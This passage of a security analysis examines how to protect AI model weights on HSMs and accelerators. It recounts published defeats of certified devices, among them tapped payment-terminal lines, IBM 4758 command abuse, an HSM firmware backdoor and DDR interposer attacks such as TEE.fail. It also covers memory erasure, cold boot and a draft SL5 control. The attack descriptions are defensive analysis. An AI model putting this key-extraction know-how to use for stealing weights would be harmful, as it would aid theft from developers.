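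Weights are easier to protect than nuclear weapons in one respect, because a developer can recover more easily from a false alarm. A military that relies on a weapon cannot accept a lock that might disable it by mistake in a war, and replacing a disabled warhead requires a factory. If an accelerator clears its memory by mistake, the developer can reload the weights from an encrypted copy, as long as the key survives elsewhere. The developer can therefore set the accelerator's sensors to trip much more readily than a weapons designer could, although this will interrupt service more often.

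The old capsule system also has a close equivalent in an HSM that holds the key to encrypted weights and releases it only for an approved load. But a warhead needs its capsule only for a strike, while a model serving users needs its weights decrypted all day. Keeping the key separate would therefore protect spare machines, shipments and backups, but would not make the running racks any safer.

Random selection of seals should work with little change for the sample testing of new accelerators called for in the draft SL5 standard. The 2010 exercise suggests that securing the accelerators between the loading dock and the rack deserves at least as much effort as examining them in the laboratory.

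## How have certified devices been defeated?

In the best-documented defeats of certified devices, attackers reached the secret without tripping the tamper sensors, so the erasure circuit never activated.

### Sensors around the wrong secret

A payment terminal in a shop reads the customer's card and takes the PIN. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2008), Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson examined two of the terminals most widely used in Britain, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, which they bought online for less than $20 each. Both had passed Visa's security evaluation. The Ingenico had also passed an evaluation by APACS, the British banks' trade association, under the name of Common Criteria, an international scheme in which government-appointed bodies certify the security of products.

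Both terminals protected their cryptographic keys fairly well. The Ingenico had a switch under the lid, contacts under the keypad, a sensor mesh across a whole layer of its circuit board, and a potted processor inside a second mesh. But the PIN and card details travelled unencrypted between the terminal and the card's chip, along a line that the tamper sensors did not properly cover. The researchers tapped this line with a bent paperclip in one model and a needle in the other. They repeated the Ingenico attack for BBC television on a terminal from a London shop, and recorded a journalist's card details and PIN without triggering the tamper detection. A thief could use the recording to make a magnetic-strip copy of the card and withdraw cash from machines that accept magnetic strips.

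The line carried unencrypted PINs because the banks had chosen cheaper cards that could not decrypt them. Drimer and colleagues estimated the saving at perhaps $1 a card over 70 million accounts. Terminal makers therefore had to protect the line physically, but apparently nobody told their engineers how much depended on it. An industry insider said that the individual modules met or exceeded best practice, but that their designers got no guidance on how the modules fitted into the system. The specifications, test documents and Visa's additional requirements came to more than 3,600 pages. Drimer and colleagues proposed instead a document of a few pages that would explain what each protected boundary guards, against whom, and what crosses it.

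They did not think the terminals could be patched. The fix was mostly to change the cards, which could support PIN encryption and stop carrying an exact copy of the magnetic strip's data. Encryption could still fail, because eight of the 15 cards they examined had no signature on the list of supported PIN checks that the terminal reads from the card. An attacker could alter that list to make the terminal send the PIN unencrypted.

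In an AI server, the equivalent mistake would be to put a fine mesh around the chip that stores the key but send plaintext weights over an unguarded cable beside it.

### Secrets released by permitted commands

IBM's Level 4 module, the 4758, had no known physical weakness in 2001. Banks used it with IBM's Common Cryptographic Architecture, a set of commands for financial work, to store the keys used to calculate customers' PINs. In *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys*, Clayton and Bond extracted such keys in a simulated bank without breaching the enclosure.

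The bank relied on dual control for protection. Three security officers each entered one part of any key brought in from another bank, so that no officer knew the whole key. One officer could still change the finished key by changing his own part, though the designers had assumed that an officer acting alone could do no harm. He could then use a series of permitted commands to obtain the bank's valuable keys, encrypted under another key that was weak enough to guess.

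Clayton and Bond needed one ten-minute session at the module and did the guessing elsewhere, on a $995 circuit board. The commands relied on DES, an old cipher with 2⁵⁶ possible keys. The board tested 33 million keys a second, so trying them all would have taken about 69 years. However, the module let a user create as many keys as he liked, and finding any one of 16,384 related keys was enough. The average wait fell to

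69 years ÷ 16,384 ≈ 37 hours.

The attack needed two such searches, and in tests each took between 5 and 37 hours.

*Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*, a 2001 Q&A from the University of Cambridge, estimated that three or four people in a bank might have the permissions needed for the attack. It also warned that the attack would leave no evidence, so the bank would suspect something only when customers complained about withdrawals they had not made.

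IBM later changed the commands to block every technique in the attack. Bond had described the general weaknesses in an earlier paper, but he and Clayton found another instance of one of them only when they built and ran the attack. A developer who commissions a review of an HSM's commands should therefore pay the reviewers to build working attacks as well as read the manual.

Other modules have had similar problems with PKCS #11, a standard set of commands that many HSMs accept. Bédrune and Campana (2019), in *Everybody be cool, this is a robbery!*, recount how the cryptocurrency exchange Gemini found that logged-in users could extract keys from SafeNet's Luna modules. One of the standard functions makes short keys from pieces of a long one, which lets an attacker guess the long key piece by piece. A 256-bit key is too long to guess whole, but guessing it as 16 pieces of 16 bits takes at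 most 16 × 65,536 tries, or about a million. A researcher had presented the same weakness at a conference twelve years earlier. SafeNet responded by disabling the weak functions by default.

### Flaws in the software inside the enclosure

Bédrune and Campana worked for Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys. They attacked an HSM on a plug-in card from a major manufacturer they did not name. The HSM was certified to FIPS 140-2 Level 3. They assumed the attacker had taken over the host server but had no password for the HSM. Within a few weeks they could run their own code inside it.

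The module ran a version of Linux from 2009, and its main program had unrestricted control of the system. Ledger's *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!* (2019) reports 14 flaws, most or all of them memory-handling errors in the software. The researchers found them largely by sending the module automatically altered messages until something failed.

The module encrypted its stored secrets under a single key, which it would erase if its sensors detected an anomaly. But the module's software needed the key to operate normally, so an attacker's code running alongside it could read the key. The key did not depend on any user's PIN, and Bédrune and Campana concluded that running code in one customer's area of the module was probably enough to get every customer's secrets.

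Besides compromising the stored keys, Bédrune and Campana altered the random number generator so that they could predict future keys, and they installed a backdoor that survived a full firmware update. The manufacturer fixed the flaws. The researchers also wrote a filter that runs in the module and rejects unneeded requests, which blocked access to most of the flaws even before they were fixed.

Ledger has a commercial interest in this subject, and its findings are hard for others to check because the product is unnamed. But the manufacturer issued fixes, which is strong evidence that the flaws were real.

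### Cases from 2024 and 2025

Entrust's nShield Connect is a server with an HSM card inside it. In 2025, Entrust disclosed several weaknesses that penetration testers had reported in the outer server. MITRE's *CVE-2025-59703* (2025), an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, records that an attacker with physical access could reach the server's internal components without leaving tamper evidence. Tenable's *CVE-2025-59696* describes a flaw that let an attacker change or erase the server's record of tamper events, and NVD's *CVE-2025-59702* describes one that let an attacker with elevated privileges falsify them. An owner who suspected an intrusion might therefore have found no sign of it on the case or in the log.

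In *Understanding the nShield Connect Appliance Security Advisory, published August 28, 2025* (2025), Entrust replied that the testers never reached the HSM card or its keys. It added that a software update blocks the USB port they used and that no customer had reported an attack. If Entrust is right, the inner boundary held when the outer one failed, which is a good reason to have two. However, a software update cannot make the metal case harder to open and close without leaving a trace.

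Attackers could exploit a flaw made public in September 2024 without opening the device. According to GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024), an attacker with physical access and expensive equipment could extract signing keys from YubiKey 5 login tokens and from the YubiHSM 2, a small HSM. Both used a cryptographic library from the chip maker Infineon. The time one calculation took depended on secret values, and the chip's electromagnetic emissions revealed the differences in timing. A mesh would not have detected the attack, because the attacker only had to measure these emissions. Kondziela (2025), in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*, describes how the security consultancy NCC Group took on a request to reproduce the attack. New firmware for both products removed the flaw.

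### What an evaluation tests

Under FIPS 140, a laboratory checks a particular version of a module against a predetermined list of requirements for its level, and the module's maker decides what counts as part of the module. The 4758's hardware and firmware had passed at Level 4 and its operating system at Level 3, but nobody had validated its banking commands. Researchers at the University of Cambridge therefore conceded that the attack had not broken the validation, but asked how much a validation is worth to a bank if it can leave out the commands the bank uses.

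Common Criteria evaluates a product against a protection profile, a document that sets out what that type of product should resist. Anyone can propose a profile, and some set very low requirements. Drimer and colleagues found one for cash machines that relied on the developer to document vulnerabilities and required only resistance to an attacker with "moderate attack potential". Evaluators under Common Criteria, and under the card industry's later PCI rules, score an attack by the time, skill, inside knowledge and equipment it takes. A product passes if every attack they can find scores high enough.

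Visa's earlier rules required that defeating a terminal's tamper detection cost more than $25,000 per terminal, or that planting a device to steal PINs cost that much, take more than ten hours, or set off the detection. According to Drimer and colleagues, the Ingenico and Dione terminals met none of these four conditions.

| Device | What the evaluation covered | What the attacker used | Attacker's resources | Repair |
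|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingenico i3300 and Dione Xtreme | Tamper detection and planted devices, against a $25,000 or ten-hour attack | The unencrypted line to the card | Physical access for minutes; a paperclip or needle and recording equipment | Better cards; the terminals stayed in use |
| IBM 4758 with banking commands | Hardware, firmware and operating system | The banking commands | One insider, ten minutes, a $995 board | New version of the commands |
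| Unnamed HSM, 2019 | The module, at Level 3 | Flaws in the software that reads requests | Two researchers, a few weeks, control of the host server | Firmware update |

Every scheme limits the testers' time, and the manufacturer usually chooses the laboratory and pays it. Drimer and colleagues argued that manufacturers therefore pick the cheapest and most lenient laboratory, and that the agencies that license laboratories appear never to have revoked a license. GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that supervises Common Criteria in the UK, replied that its direct involvement in each certification counters any pressure on laboratories to be lenient.

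GCHQ's reply did not apply to the Ingenico terminal, because it was only "Common Criteria Evaluated", not "Common Criteria Certified". APACS had approved the terminal based on a secret report from a laboratory it refused to name, and GCHQ had no knowledge of the device. A buyer who did not know the difference between the two phrases would have wrongly believed that the government had checked the terminal.

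Drimer and colleagues suggested a reward for anyone who breaks an evaluated product on which the public has to rely. The body that licensed the evaluation laboratory would pay $10,000 or $100,000 per vulnerability, depending on the level of the evaluation. Careless testing would then cost that body money, whereas at present the losses fall mostly on the people who relied on the certificate.

### Why a pass does not show resistance to a state

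Visa's threshold of $25,000 per terminal is reasonable for card fraud, since few thieves will spend more on a terminal than they can steal through it. It is far too low for weights that cost tens of millions of dollars to train. The draft SL5 standard assumes an adversary with up to $1 billion, or 40,000 times as much.

The ten-hour threshold is also easier for a state to get under than it looks, because the state can buy the same model of device, practise on a hundred of them for years and build special tools before going near the target. The work at the target may then take only minutes, as it did for the researchers with the payment terminals.

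Certification often also assumes a guarded site. Entrust argued that the nShield flaws matter less partly because FIPS 140 and Common Criteria require its products to be kept in physically secure environments. That argument is reasonable if the threat is a burglar, but not if it is a bribed technician who already works inside the secure environment.

A classified evaluation could correct some of this. Government testers may know attack techniques unknown to commercial laboratories, don't need to please the manufacturer, and can work for longer. They could test an accelerator against the expertise the draft standard expects of a top state. But outsiders would learn the result and not the reasons for it. An agency that found a flaw might also prefer to keep it secret and use it against foreign users of the same chip. Government testers also miss flaws, as the National Security Agency did with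 Sandia's prototype weapon lock.

A developer can still learn more from any evaluation, public or classified, by asking how long the testers worked, whether they had the full design, which software they examined, and whether they were allowed to start inside the building.

### How much do rare failures and silent attackers tell us?

Defenders of certification can point out that few failures have been published, even though a great many devices are in service. APACS said compromises of terminals in Britain were minimal and that the banks had found them quickly.

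This would be stronger evidence if many people had examined the devices. Manufacturers had offered more than 200 types of terminal for sale in Europe by 2008, and Drimer and colleagues described their study as the first open evaluation of any of them. The merchants who helped them did so secretly because they feared retribution from their banks. HSMs get even less attention. Ledger wrote that security teams seldom examine them because they are expensive and kept in secure locations, so there is almost no independent information about them.

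The published record can't establish a failure rate for certified devices, high or low. The two terminal models that the Cambridge team broke do suggest that flaws were common. If only a tenth of all models were flawed, two picked at random would both be flawed 1% of the time, compared with 25% if half were. But the team chose popular models, not random ones, and people rarely publish a paper about a device they failed to break. Suppose ten teams had each tried two models and only a team that broke both would publish. Even if only a tenth of models were flawed, the chance of at least one such paper would be nearly 10%.

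Critics of certification reply that successful attackers keep quiet, and some did try to. Shell withdrew terminals from its British fuel stations in 2006 after a fraud that involved tampering, and in 2008 defendants in two criminal cases were accused of stealing eight-figure sums with tampered terminals. Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson noted in *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities* that court rules kept the details of such cases from the public. Meanwhile, banks told customers who complained that the system was secure.

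We would also see no reports if nobody had succeeded, so the lack of reports isn't evidence that somebody has. It is some evidence that nobody has, but its strength depends on whether victims would eventually notice a theft. Card fraud gets noticed because customers see money leave their accounts. According to APACS, counterfeit cards cost £72.3 million in the first half of 2007, so tampered terminals caused at most that much counterfeit-card fraud in that period. Nobody can put a similar limit on losses from stolen weights, because copying a model doesn't cause its owner a loss that appears on a statement. Entrust's lack of reported attacks is also weaker evidence than usual, because the flaws let an intruder erase the records that would have prompted a report.

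Clayton and Bond, and later Bédrune and Campana, were free to attack their modules in any way they liked, and both teams got the keys without going through the potting. This suggests that the enclosures were harder to beat than the software. It doesn't show whether either enclosure would withstand a well-equipped state laboratory, which may have to attack the enclosure once the owner has fixed the software.

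### What this means for weights

A tamper response can work independently of a machine's main software, as the 4758's does. But an erasure circuit that monitors for broken wires and abnormal voltages cannot detect that the software is leaking secrets, because the leak causes nothing electrically unusual.

An AI server has more of this software than an HSM, including drivers, accelerator firmware and the program that serves the model, and it must answer user requests all day. A hardware cap on outgoing data slows the theft of the weights but doesn't protect the key that decrypts them. Even a connection limited to one byte a second could leak a 32-byte key in 32 seconds. An intruder who already had an encrypted copy of the weights, perhaps from a poorly guarded backup, could then decrypt them.

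The commands that release keys therefore need the most rigorous testing. They should only return keys encrypted for an approved accelerator, and testers need to try them in combination, since each command used against the 4758 was legitimate by itself. The same case shows that requiring two people to approve the loading of weights is not enough if one of them can alter what the other has approved. A filter like Bédrune and Campana's would also help, and should be easier to write for a server that only needs to accept prompts and return answers than for an HSM with hundreds of functions.

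In both HSM cases, the maker fixed the flaw with new software, so a sealed machine that refuses all updates would have kept the flaw permanently. But the 2019 backdoor survived a full update because the compromised software controlled the installation of its own replacement. The owner could erase the machine's keys before each update and reload them only after separate hardware, which the main software can't alter, has checked the new version. This would interrupt service and would not protect against an undiscovered flaw in the new version.

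## Why are weights in use harder to protect than weights in storage?

Erasing a central key does not protect the weights of a model that is already serving users, because those weights are decrypted in the memory of the accelerators running it.

### One key, thousands of plaintext parts

Homomorphic encryption could let a model run without decrypting its weights. However, *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, concludes that the technique cannot yet deliver the scale and speed that AI models need.

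*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes how serving software copies the weights into high-bandwidth memory (HBM) when the service starts and leaves them there until it stops. The accelerator reads the weights repeatedly but never changes them, so an intruder who misses part of the model can copy it later.

Suppose a model takes up two terabytes and each accelerator has 288 GB of HBM. The model needs at least seven accelerators, and eight would leave some room for users' data. With eight accelerators per copy, a site with 8,000 accelerators would hold 1,000 complete copies in plaintext, each split into eight parts. A thief would need all eight parts, but they could come from different copies.

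Running many copies of a model makes it harder to erase. Suppose a data center has 8,000 accelerators in groups of eight, and each group holds one copy of the model, split into eight parts. When an alarm sounds, every accelerator tries to clear its memory, and one in a hundred fails, independently of the others. A thief who seizes one group gets the whole model only if all eight accelerators fail, a chance of one in 10¹⁶. If he seizes all 8,000, about ten accelerators holding each part will have failed to erase it, and the chance that every part survives somewhere in the building is over 99.9%. He would still have to find the right machines and read them, but soldiers who take over a data center, as they did in Myanmar, may have time to do that.

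### What confidential computing encrypts

Confidential computing is a set of processor features that isolate and encrypt a running workload and prove to a remote party what is running. The proof, called attestation, is a statement about the hardware and its software, signed with a key built into the chip.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how two generations of Nvidia accelerators protect data in use. The host processor first sets up an isolated virtual machine whose memory the rest of the host cannot read. Software in that virtual machine agrees on a secret key with the accelerator and checks the accelerator's attestation. The two then exchange only encrypted data. The accelerator decrypts what it receives and keeps it in a part of its memory that the host cannot read.

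In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design, the protected program gets the weights' data key in a similar way. The program sends its attestation to a key server. If the server accepts the attestation, it encrypts the data key so that only that program can decrypt it, then sends the program the encrypted key.

Encrypting the links protects against attacks like Hermes, cited by Jain and colleagues, in which an observer reconstructed a neural network exactly from the traffic between the host and the accelerator. But link encryption stops at the accelerator. According to Jain and colleagues, confidential computing on Hopper and Blackwell controls who may read the HBM but leaves its contents in plaintext. Nvidia's white paper supports this in its description of the data flow, where the accelerator decrypts the data before processing it, although one sentence mentions keys for encrypting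 "GPU memories", which might suggest otherwise.

| Where the data is | Hopper | Blackwell | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between host and accelerator | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Between accelerators | Plaintext in the eight-accelerator mode | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| In HBM | Plaintext, with access control | Plaintext, with access control | Not on Nvidia's list of encrypted paths |

Nvidia left out encryption between Hopper accelerators to improve performance. Blackwell encrypts traffic between accelerators in groups of up to eight. Rubin, the newest generation, extends the protected area to a whole rack of 72 accelerators and 36 host processors, and Nvidia reports that Rubin systems are shipping.

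VentureBeat wrote that the Rubin rack "encrypts every bus", which goes further than Nvidia's technical description. Nvidia lists encryption for the links between processors, between accelerators, and to other devices. The list omits the bus between an accelerator's compute chip and its HBM. Nvidia's product page *Confidential AI Solutions* claims that Rubin protects the accelerator's memory, but that could mean access control rather than encryption. A buyer should ask whether data in the HBM is encrypted. The same question applies to AMD's competing Helios rack, which VentureBeat described as prioritizing open standards, whereas Nvidia builds confidential computing into every component.

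Many operators don't use the protection they have. Jain and colleagues wrote that most models are served without confidential computing, which they said adds a delay of roughly 10 to 20%. Nvidia claims that performance with confidential computing is up to 98% of normal. The two figures may reflect different hardware and workloads, and Nvidia has an interest in reporting a smaller slowdown.

Nvidia's promise also has limits. Its white paper covers "basic physical attacks" and excludes "sophisticated physical attacks", but doesn't define the boundary precisely. It gives an interposer, a small device inserted into a connection to read the traffic, as an example of a basic attack. Nvidia's stated goal was that "interposers on buses such as PCIe and DDR memory cannot leak data or code." DDR memory is the ordinary memory that plugs into the host's circuit board, and Nvidia relies on the makers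 of the host processor to protect it.

### Three attacks on the host's memory

Between the end of September and the end of October 2025, researchers published three attacks that used interposers on DDR memory. All three targeted the host processor's protected areas, known as trusted execution environments (TEEs).

| Attack | Equipment cost | Access | What it exposed | Vendors' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
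| Battering RAM | About $50 | A device at a DDR4 memory slot | Protected memory on Intel machines; attestation on AMD machines | Physical attacks are outside the promised protection |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | A device at a DDR4 memory slot, for under 45 minutes | Intel attestation key | Physical attacks are outside the promised protection |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | A device at a DDR5 memory slot, plus control of the operating system | Intel and AMD keys, including attestation keys | Intel and AMD plan no fix |

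Battering RAM came from a group that included researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. It was the cheapest of the three but worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, reports that WireTap's developers used a stolen attestation key to forge an attestation and join the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its data encrypted. The network accepted the forgery and sent them the seed that protects its secrets.

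TEE.fail extended the problem to DDR5, which current servers use. According to SC Media, Intel and AMD encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer on the memory bus can therefore tell when a value repeats, and the researchers used this to extract keys. The Hacker News' *New TEE.Fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that some keys came from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted. Nvidia's link encryption avoids this particular weakness by changing one of its inputs for every message.

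The attack takes three minutes, according to a press account quoted in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025). That probably excludes preparation, because SecurityWeek reported that the researchers soldered their interposer to a memory module. A technician who replaces memory modules would have a good reason to open the server, but would also need to compromise the operating system or work with someone who could.

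TEE.fail broke attestation, the proof that an accelerator is running in a protected environment, without reading the accelerator's HBM. This let the researchers run AI workloads without the protection while appearing to have it. For weights, the likely consequence is worse than a leak from one server. A key server that accepts a forged attestation would release the data key, and a thief with an encrypted copy of the weights could then decrypt all of it without physical access to an accelerator.

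An attacker might not need access to the owner's building. If the key server accepts any genuine processor, he can buy one and extract its attestation key in his own laboratory. WireTap recommends that networks stop admitting arbitrary machines. A model owner can similarly have the key server accept only processors on a list, so that the attacker needs access to one of those. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggested keeping the key server offline except when a model has to load, so that a forged request at any other time gets no answer.

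A more thorough remedy is to stop trusting the host and let the accelerator hold its own keys, as the draft SL5 standard requires. Thiergart and colleagues pointed to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend accelerators that excludes the host processor from the trusted hardware. This would remove the dependence on the host that TEE.fail exploited, but the weights would still be in plaintext in the HBM.

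### Memory inside the package

HBM is much harder to tap than DDR memory. A DDR module plugs into a slot, and an attacker can insert an interposer between the two. HBM sits beside the compute chip in the same sealed package, with no connector between them. More than a thousand very fine wires carry the data over a few millimetres. An attacker would have to remove the cooling and open the package without damaging these wires, while the accelerator kept running at around a kilowatt.

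None of the three 2025 attacks involved opening the accelerator package and probing the memory inside. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing*, a set of personal notes by ksayid, lists this kind of attack as out of scope because it is physically destructive. That is reasonable for a thief with $1,000 of equipment, but a state laboratory would accept destroying an accelerator if it could extract the weights first. People also considered DDR5 hard to tap until researchers did it with second-hand equipment.

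An intruder may also get the data without opening the package. Jain and colleagues cited an attack called TunnelS, in which altered driver software copied data out of HBM through the accelerator's normal connection while the model kept running. Confidential computing is supposed to prevent this, but it depends on firmware to do so.

Developers of the serving software must also take care to keep weights in HBM. On Rubin, programs can treat HBM and the host's memory as one pool, and each host processor can have up to 1.5 TB of memory. Nvidia put that memory on removable modules so that technicians can replace them easily. A developer who stores a second model there to save time moves its weights out of the sealed package, and those weights are in plaintext unless the host encrypts its memory. Even with encryption, the 2025 attacks show that a determined observer may learn a lot from host memory.

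Jain and colleagues proposed making stolen memory contents harder to interpret. Serving software normally stores the weights in long, regular blocks, which makes a raw copy easy to piece together. Their system, CloakLM, scatters the blocks and shuffles the order of the layers. In tests on Llama and Qwen models, it ran at close to normal speed. They described the goal as making theft harder, not achieving secrecy. Anyone who obtains the map of the pieces can reassemble the model. The owner could erase the map in an emergency, but the pieces would still contain the real weights, and a state could spend months fitting them together. CloakLM might therefore delay a competitor, but it does not replace clearing the memory.

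### How fast can an accelerator clear its memory?

The owner has three ways to get rid of plaintext in HBM after an alarm: cut the power, overwrite the memory, or discard a key inside the chip. Discarding the key would work only if the HBM were encrypted.

Overwriting is the easiest to calculate. The minimum time is

memory capacity ÷ writing speed.

Nvidia gives a memory speed of 8 TB/s for Blackwell, so filling its 288 GB of memory takes 36 milliseconds (288 ÷ 8,000 = 0.036 seconds). Rubin has the same capacity at up to 22 TB/s, which cuts the time to 13 milliseconds. By VentureBeat's figures for the Helios rack, 31 TB of HBM and 1.4 PB/s in total, filling the rack's memory takes 22 milliseconds.

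Accelerators can all overwrite their own memory at once, so a hall of 8,000 takes no longer than one. This is much faster than overwriting two terabytes on ordinary drives, which takes 400 seconds.

These times are lower limits because an accelerator rarely reaches its maximum speed and has to stop its current work first. They also apply only if the accelerator produces the zeros or random values itself. If the host had to send them over the usual connection, at about 128 GB/s in one direction, overwriting would take 2.25 seconds. Filling the host's own 1.5 TB of memory at Rubin's 1.2 TB/s takes 1.25 seconds, almost a hundred times as long as filling the HBM beside it.

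An intruder who copies data over that same connection also needs at least 2.25 seconds for 288 GB. If overwriting starts at the same moment as the copying, the intruder gets less than 5 GB before the memory is blank. The amount copied therefore depends mostly on how quickly the intrusion is detected. With a sensor that reacts in 10 milliseconds, as in the earlier HSM example, a Blackwell accelerator would be blank after 46 milliseconds. With the anti-tamper radio, which may take 2.5 seconds to detect a needle, the intruder could finish copying before the overwriting began.

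| Response | Time after detection | Needs power? | What may be left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the power | Milliseconds to disconnect, then an uncertain time for the data to fade | No | Much of the data, if the memory is cold |
| Overwrite the HBM | At least 36 ms on Blackwell, 13 ms on Rubin | Yes, until it finishes | Anything not yet overwritten |
| Discard an on-chip key | Under 1 ms, if it matches an HSM | Very little | Ciphertext in HBM; plaintext in the compute cores until they clear too |

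Discarding a key is the best of the three, but it requires the accelerator to decrypt all the data it reads from HBM. Jain and colleagues wrote that the overhead would be prohibitive, but they did not measure it. Nvidia's figures suggest that it may be expensive rather than impossible. Rubin already encrypts its links to other accelerators at up to 3.6 TB/s in both directions combined. Its HBM is about six times as fast, so encryption hardware for HBM would need roughly six times the capacity. It would also have to add almost no delay, because the compute cores read the memory constantly.

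The deterministic encryption that failed on host processors might also be enough for this purpose. It leaks information when a value changes and later changes back, but weights stay the same while the model runs. An observer would see which parts of the memory the accelerator reads and in what order, which should reveal little about the weights' values. Users' data and cryptographic keys change, so they would need stronger encryption.

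### What stays in the memory after the power goes off

HBM is dynamic memory, which stores each bit as a small electric charge. The charge leaks away, so the memory has to refresh it every few tens of milliseconds. Manufacturers set this interval for the weakest cells. Most cells hold their charge much longer, so not all the data disappears within a fraction of a second of losing power.

Reading the data that remains in memory after the power is cut is called a cold-boot attack, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic list it among the risks to confidential computing. In the best-known demonstration, a group led from Princeton University tested ordinary memory modules in 2008. At normal temperatures, the data disappeared completely in between a few seconds and about half a minute. When the researchers cooled the modules to about −50 °C, less than 1% of the bits had decayed after ten minutes without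 power.

Those modules are old, and the results may not apply to HBM. A working accelerator is hot, and charge leaks faster from hot memory. The thief also can't pull out the HBM and plug it into another machine. He has to restart the same accelerator, which runs only firmware signed by Nvidia, or open the package and connect to the memory directly. An owner who relies on cutting the power should still measure how long data lasts in the actual package, both hot and cold, as Skorobogatov recommended for the static memory in HSMs.

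Weights also need to decay further than a key does. Skorobogatov estimates that a 128-bit key is safe only after at least a fifth of the cells have changed, because the thief has to find every wrong bit. A model can probably tolerate some wrong bits, since a small error in one weight out of billions has little effect. Errors in the leading bits do more damage, but the thief can correct many of them by comparing copies. If he recovers three copies of the same part, each with 1% of its bits wrong at random, and takes the majority value for each bit, only about 0.03% will be wrong. He could then repair the remaining damage by training the model a little further.

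Energy stored in the rack might keep the memory powered for a moment after someone opens the main switch. AI workloads draw power in sudden bursts, and Nvidia gave Rubin racks about six times as much local energy storage as the previous generation to smooth them out. A tamper response that cuts the power would also have to disconnect each accelerator from this stored energy.

The rack's stored energy could also help power the overwriting of weights. An accelerator that draws a kilowatt for 36 milliseconds uses 36 joules, less than a thousandth of what a phone battery holds. But Nvidia designed the accelerator trays so that technicians can pull them out of a running rack, and a removed tray loses access to the rack's stored energy, so each tray would need a small reserve of its own.

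### Attackers who disable the response first

The calculations so far assume that the response works when the alarm goes off, but a capable attacker will try to prevent that. Overwriting gives the attacker the most opportunities because it needs a working clock, memory controller, power supply and firmware, and stopping any one of them is enough. IBM's 4758 could erase its keys even after an attacker had disabled its processor, whereas an accelerator that runs its erasure in ordinary firmware needs a working processor to do it.

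Nvidia's accelerators already clean up their state at the end of a protected session, but they do this as part of an orderly shutdown, when nobody is interfering. An emergency cleanup would need its own trigger that neither the host nor an administrator could switch off.

A chip that holds the key internally could be designed to keep it only while it receives a fresh signal from the tamper sensors every few milliseconds. Cutting the sensor wire, stopping the clock or removing the power would then erase the key instead of preventing its erasure. To keep the key from being erased, an attacker would have to forge the signal, which is hard if each signal depends on a secret inside the sensor. However, a loose cable would also wipe the accelerator, and the owner would have to reload the weights.

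The responses work best in combination. The accelerator should discard any key first, then overwrite the memory, and cut the power last, because it cannot overwrite anything once the power is off.

### What control SR-9 requires

The draft SL5 standard calls for tamper protection wherever confidential data is in plaintext. This is part of SR-9, a control on tamper resistance and detection taken from a US government catalogue of security measures. The catalogue's version specifies only "a tamper protection program", and Thiergart and colleagues added the guidance on AI accelerators. An addition to the control, SR-9(1), covers the chip manufacturers' own work.

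Read literally, SR-9 covers the accelerator and any host memory that holds decrypted weights. The confidential computing described above doesn't meet the requirement because it isolates the decrypted weights from other software but has no sensor to detect someone opening the package.

The control sets no time limit for the response and doesn't specify which types of attack the protection must withstand. The same standard requires devices that encrypt traffic between buildings to be validated to at least FIPS 140-3 Level 3, but it has no equivalent requirement for accelerators. Its acceptance tests for a sample of new accelerators check that the host cannot read protected memory, that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned code. They don't include triggering the tamper response or checking what remains in the HBM afterwards. An owner could therefore claim to meet SR-9 with a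 switch under the lid and a slow erasure routine.

A useful requirement would include a number, such as requiring the accelerator to make its HBM unreadable within 50 milliseconds of an alarm, even with external power cut and the host under the attacker's control. A laboratory could test this on a few units and check the memory for surviving data.

According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's summary, RAND calls for the protected environment for SL4 and SL5 models to resist physical attacks. Chip vendors mostly exclude these attacks from their security guarantees, so someone has to either persuade the vendors to cover them or build the protection separately.

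Thiergart and colleagues doubt that the vendors will deliver in time, and they list as an open question whether accelerators that meet the hardware requirements will be available for deployment. They want AI laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, at most three years after the draft appeared. But they warn that hardware security features take years to develop and that customers have to influence a chip while its architecture is still under discussion. HBM encryption with a discardable key is one such feature, and nobody can add it to an accelerator that has already been manufactured.

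Overwriting the weights may be achievable sooner. The memory is already fast enough, and the chip maker might be able to add the function through new firmware, triggered by sensors that the owner installs around the accelerator. Overwriting would be weaker than discarding a key, because an attacker could stop it by interrupting the power or taking control of the firmware. But without it, an accelerator would keep its weights in plaintext until someone switched it off.

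## Where should the protected boundary run in a rack of accelerators?

The protected boundary is the closed surface inside which secrets may exist unencrypted. Designers could draw it around a chip package, a circuit board, a tray of several accelerators, a whole rack or a room. Thiergart and colleagues list the choice between rack, room and building as an open question in the draft SL5 standard.

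A larger boundary encloses more links, which can then carry plaintext. It also encloses more parts that can break, and each repair is a reason to open it.

### Who is on the outside?

The most detailed public designs are for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving each accelerator a secure processor that enforces agreed rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run. Rival states could then trust each other's claims about AI development.

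The attacker in this scheme is the accelerator's owner, who controls the building, the power and the guards, and can work on an enclosure for months. A developer protecting its own weights is in a better position because it can post guards, inspect the hardware and decide who repairs it. It loses that advantage if soldiers seize the site or an attacker bribes the staff.

The developer is worse off in another respect, because a thief needs only one copy of the weights, while a state that cheats on an agreement about large training runs needs thousands of accelerators. Suppose each accelerator has its own enclosure, and defeating one unnoticed costs $100,000. Cheating with 10,000 accelerators would cost $1 billion, the entire budget of the adversary in the draft standard. Stealing a model spread over eight accelerators would cost $800,000. An enclosure that is good enough for a treaty could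 therefore be much too weak to protect weights.

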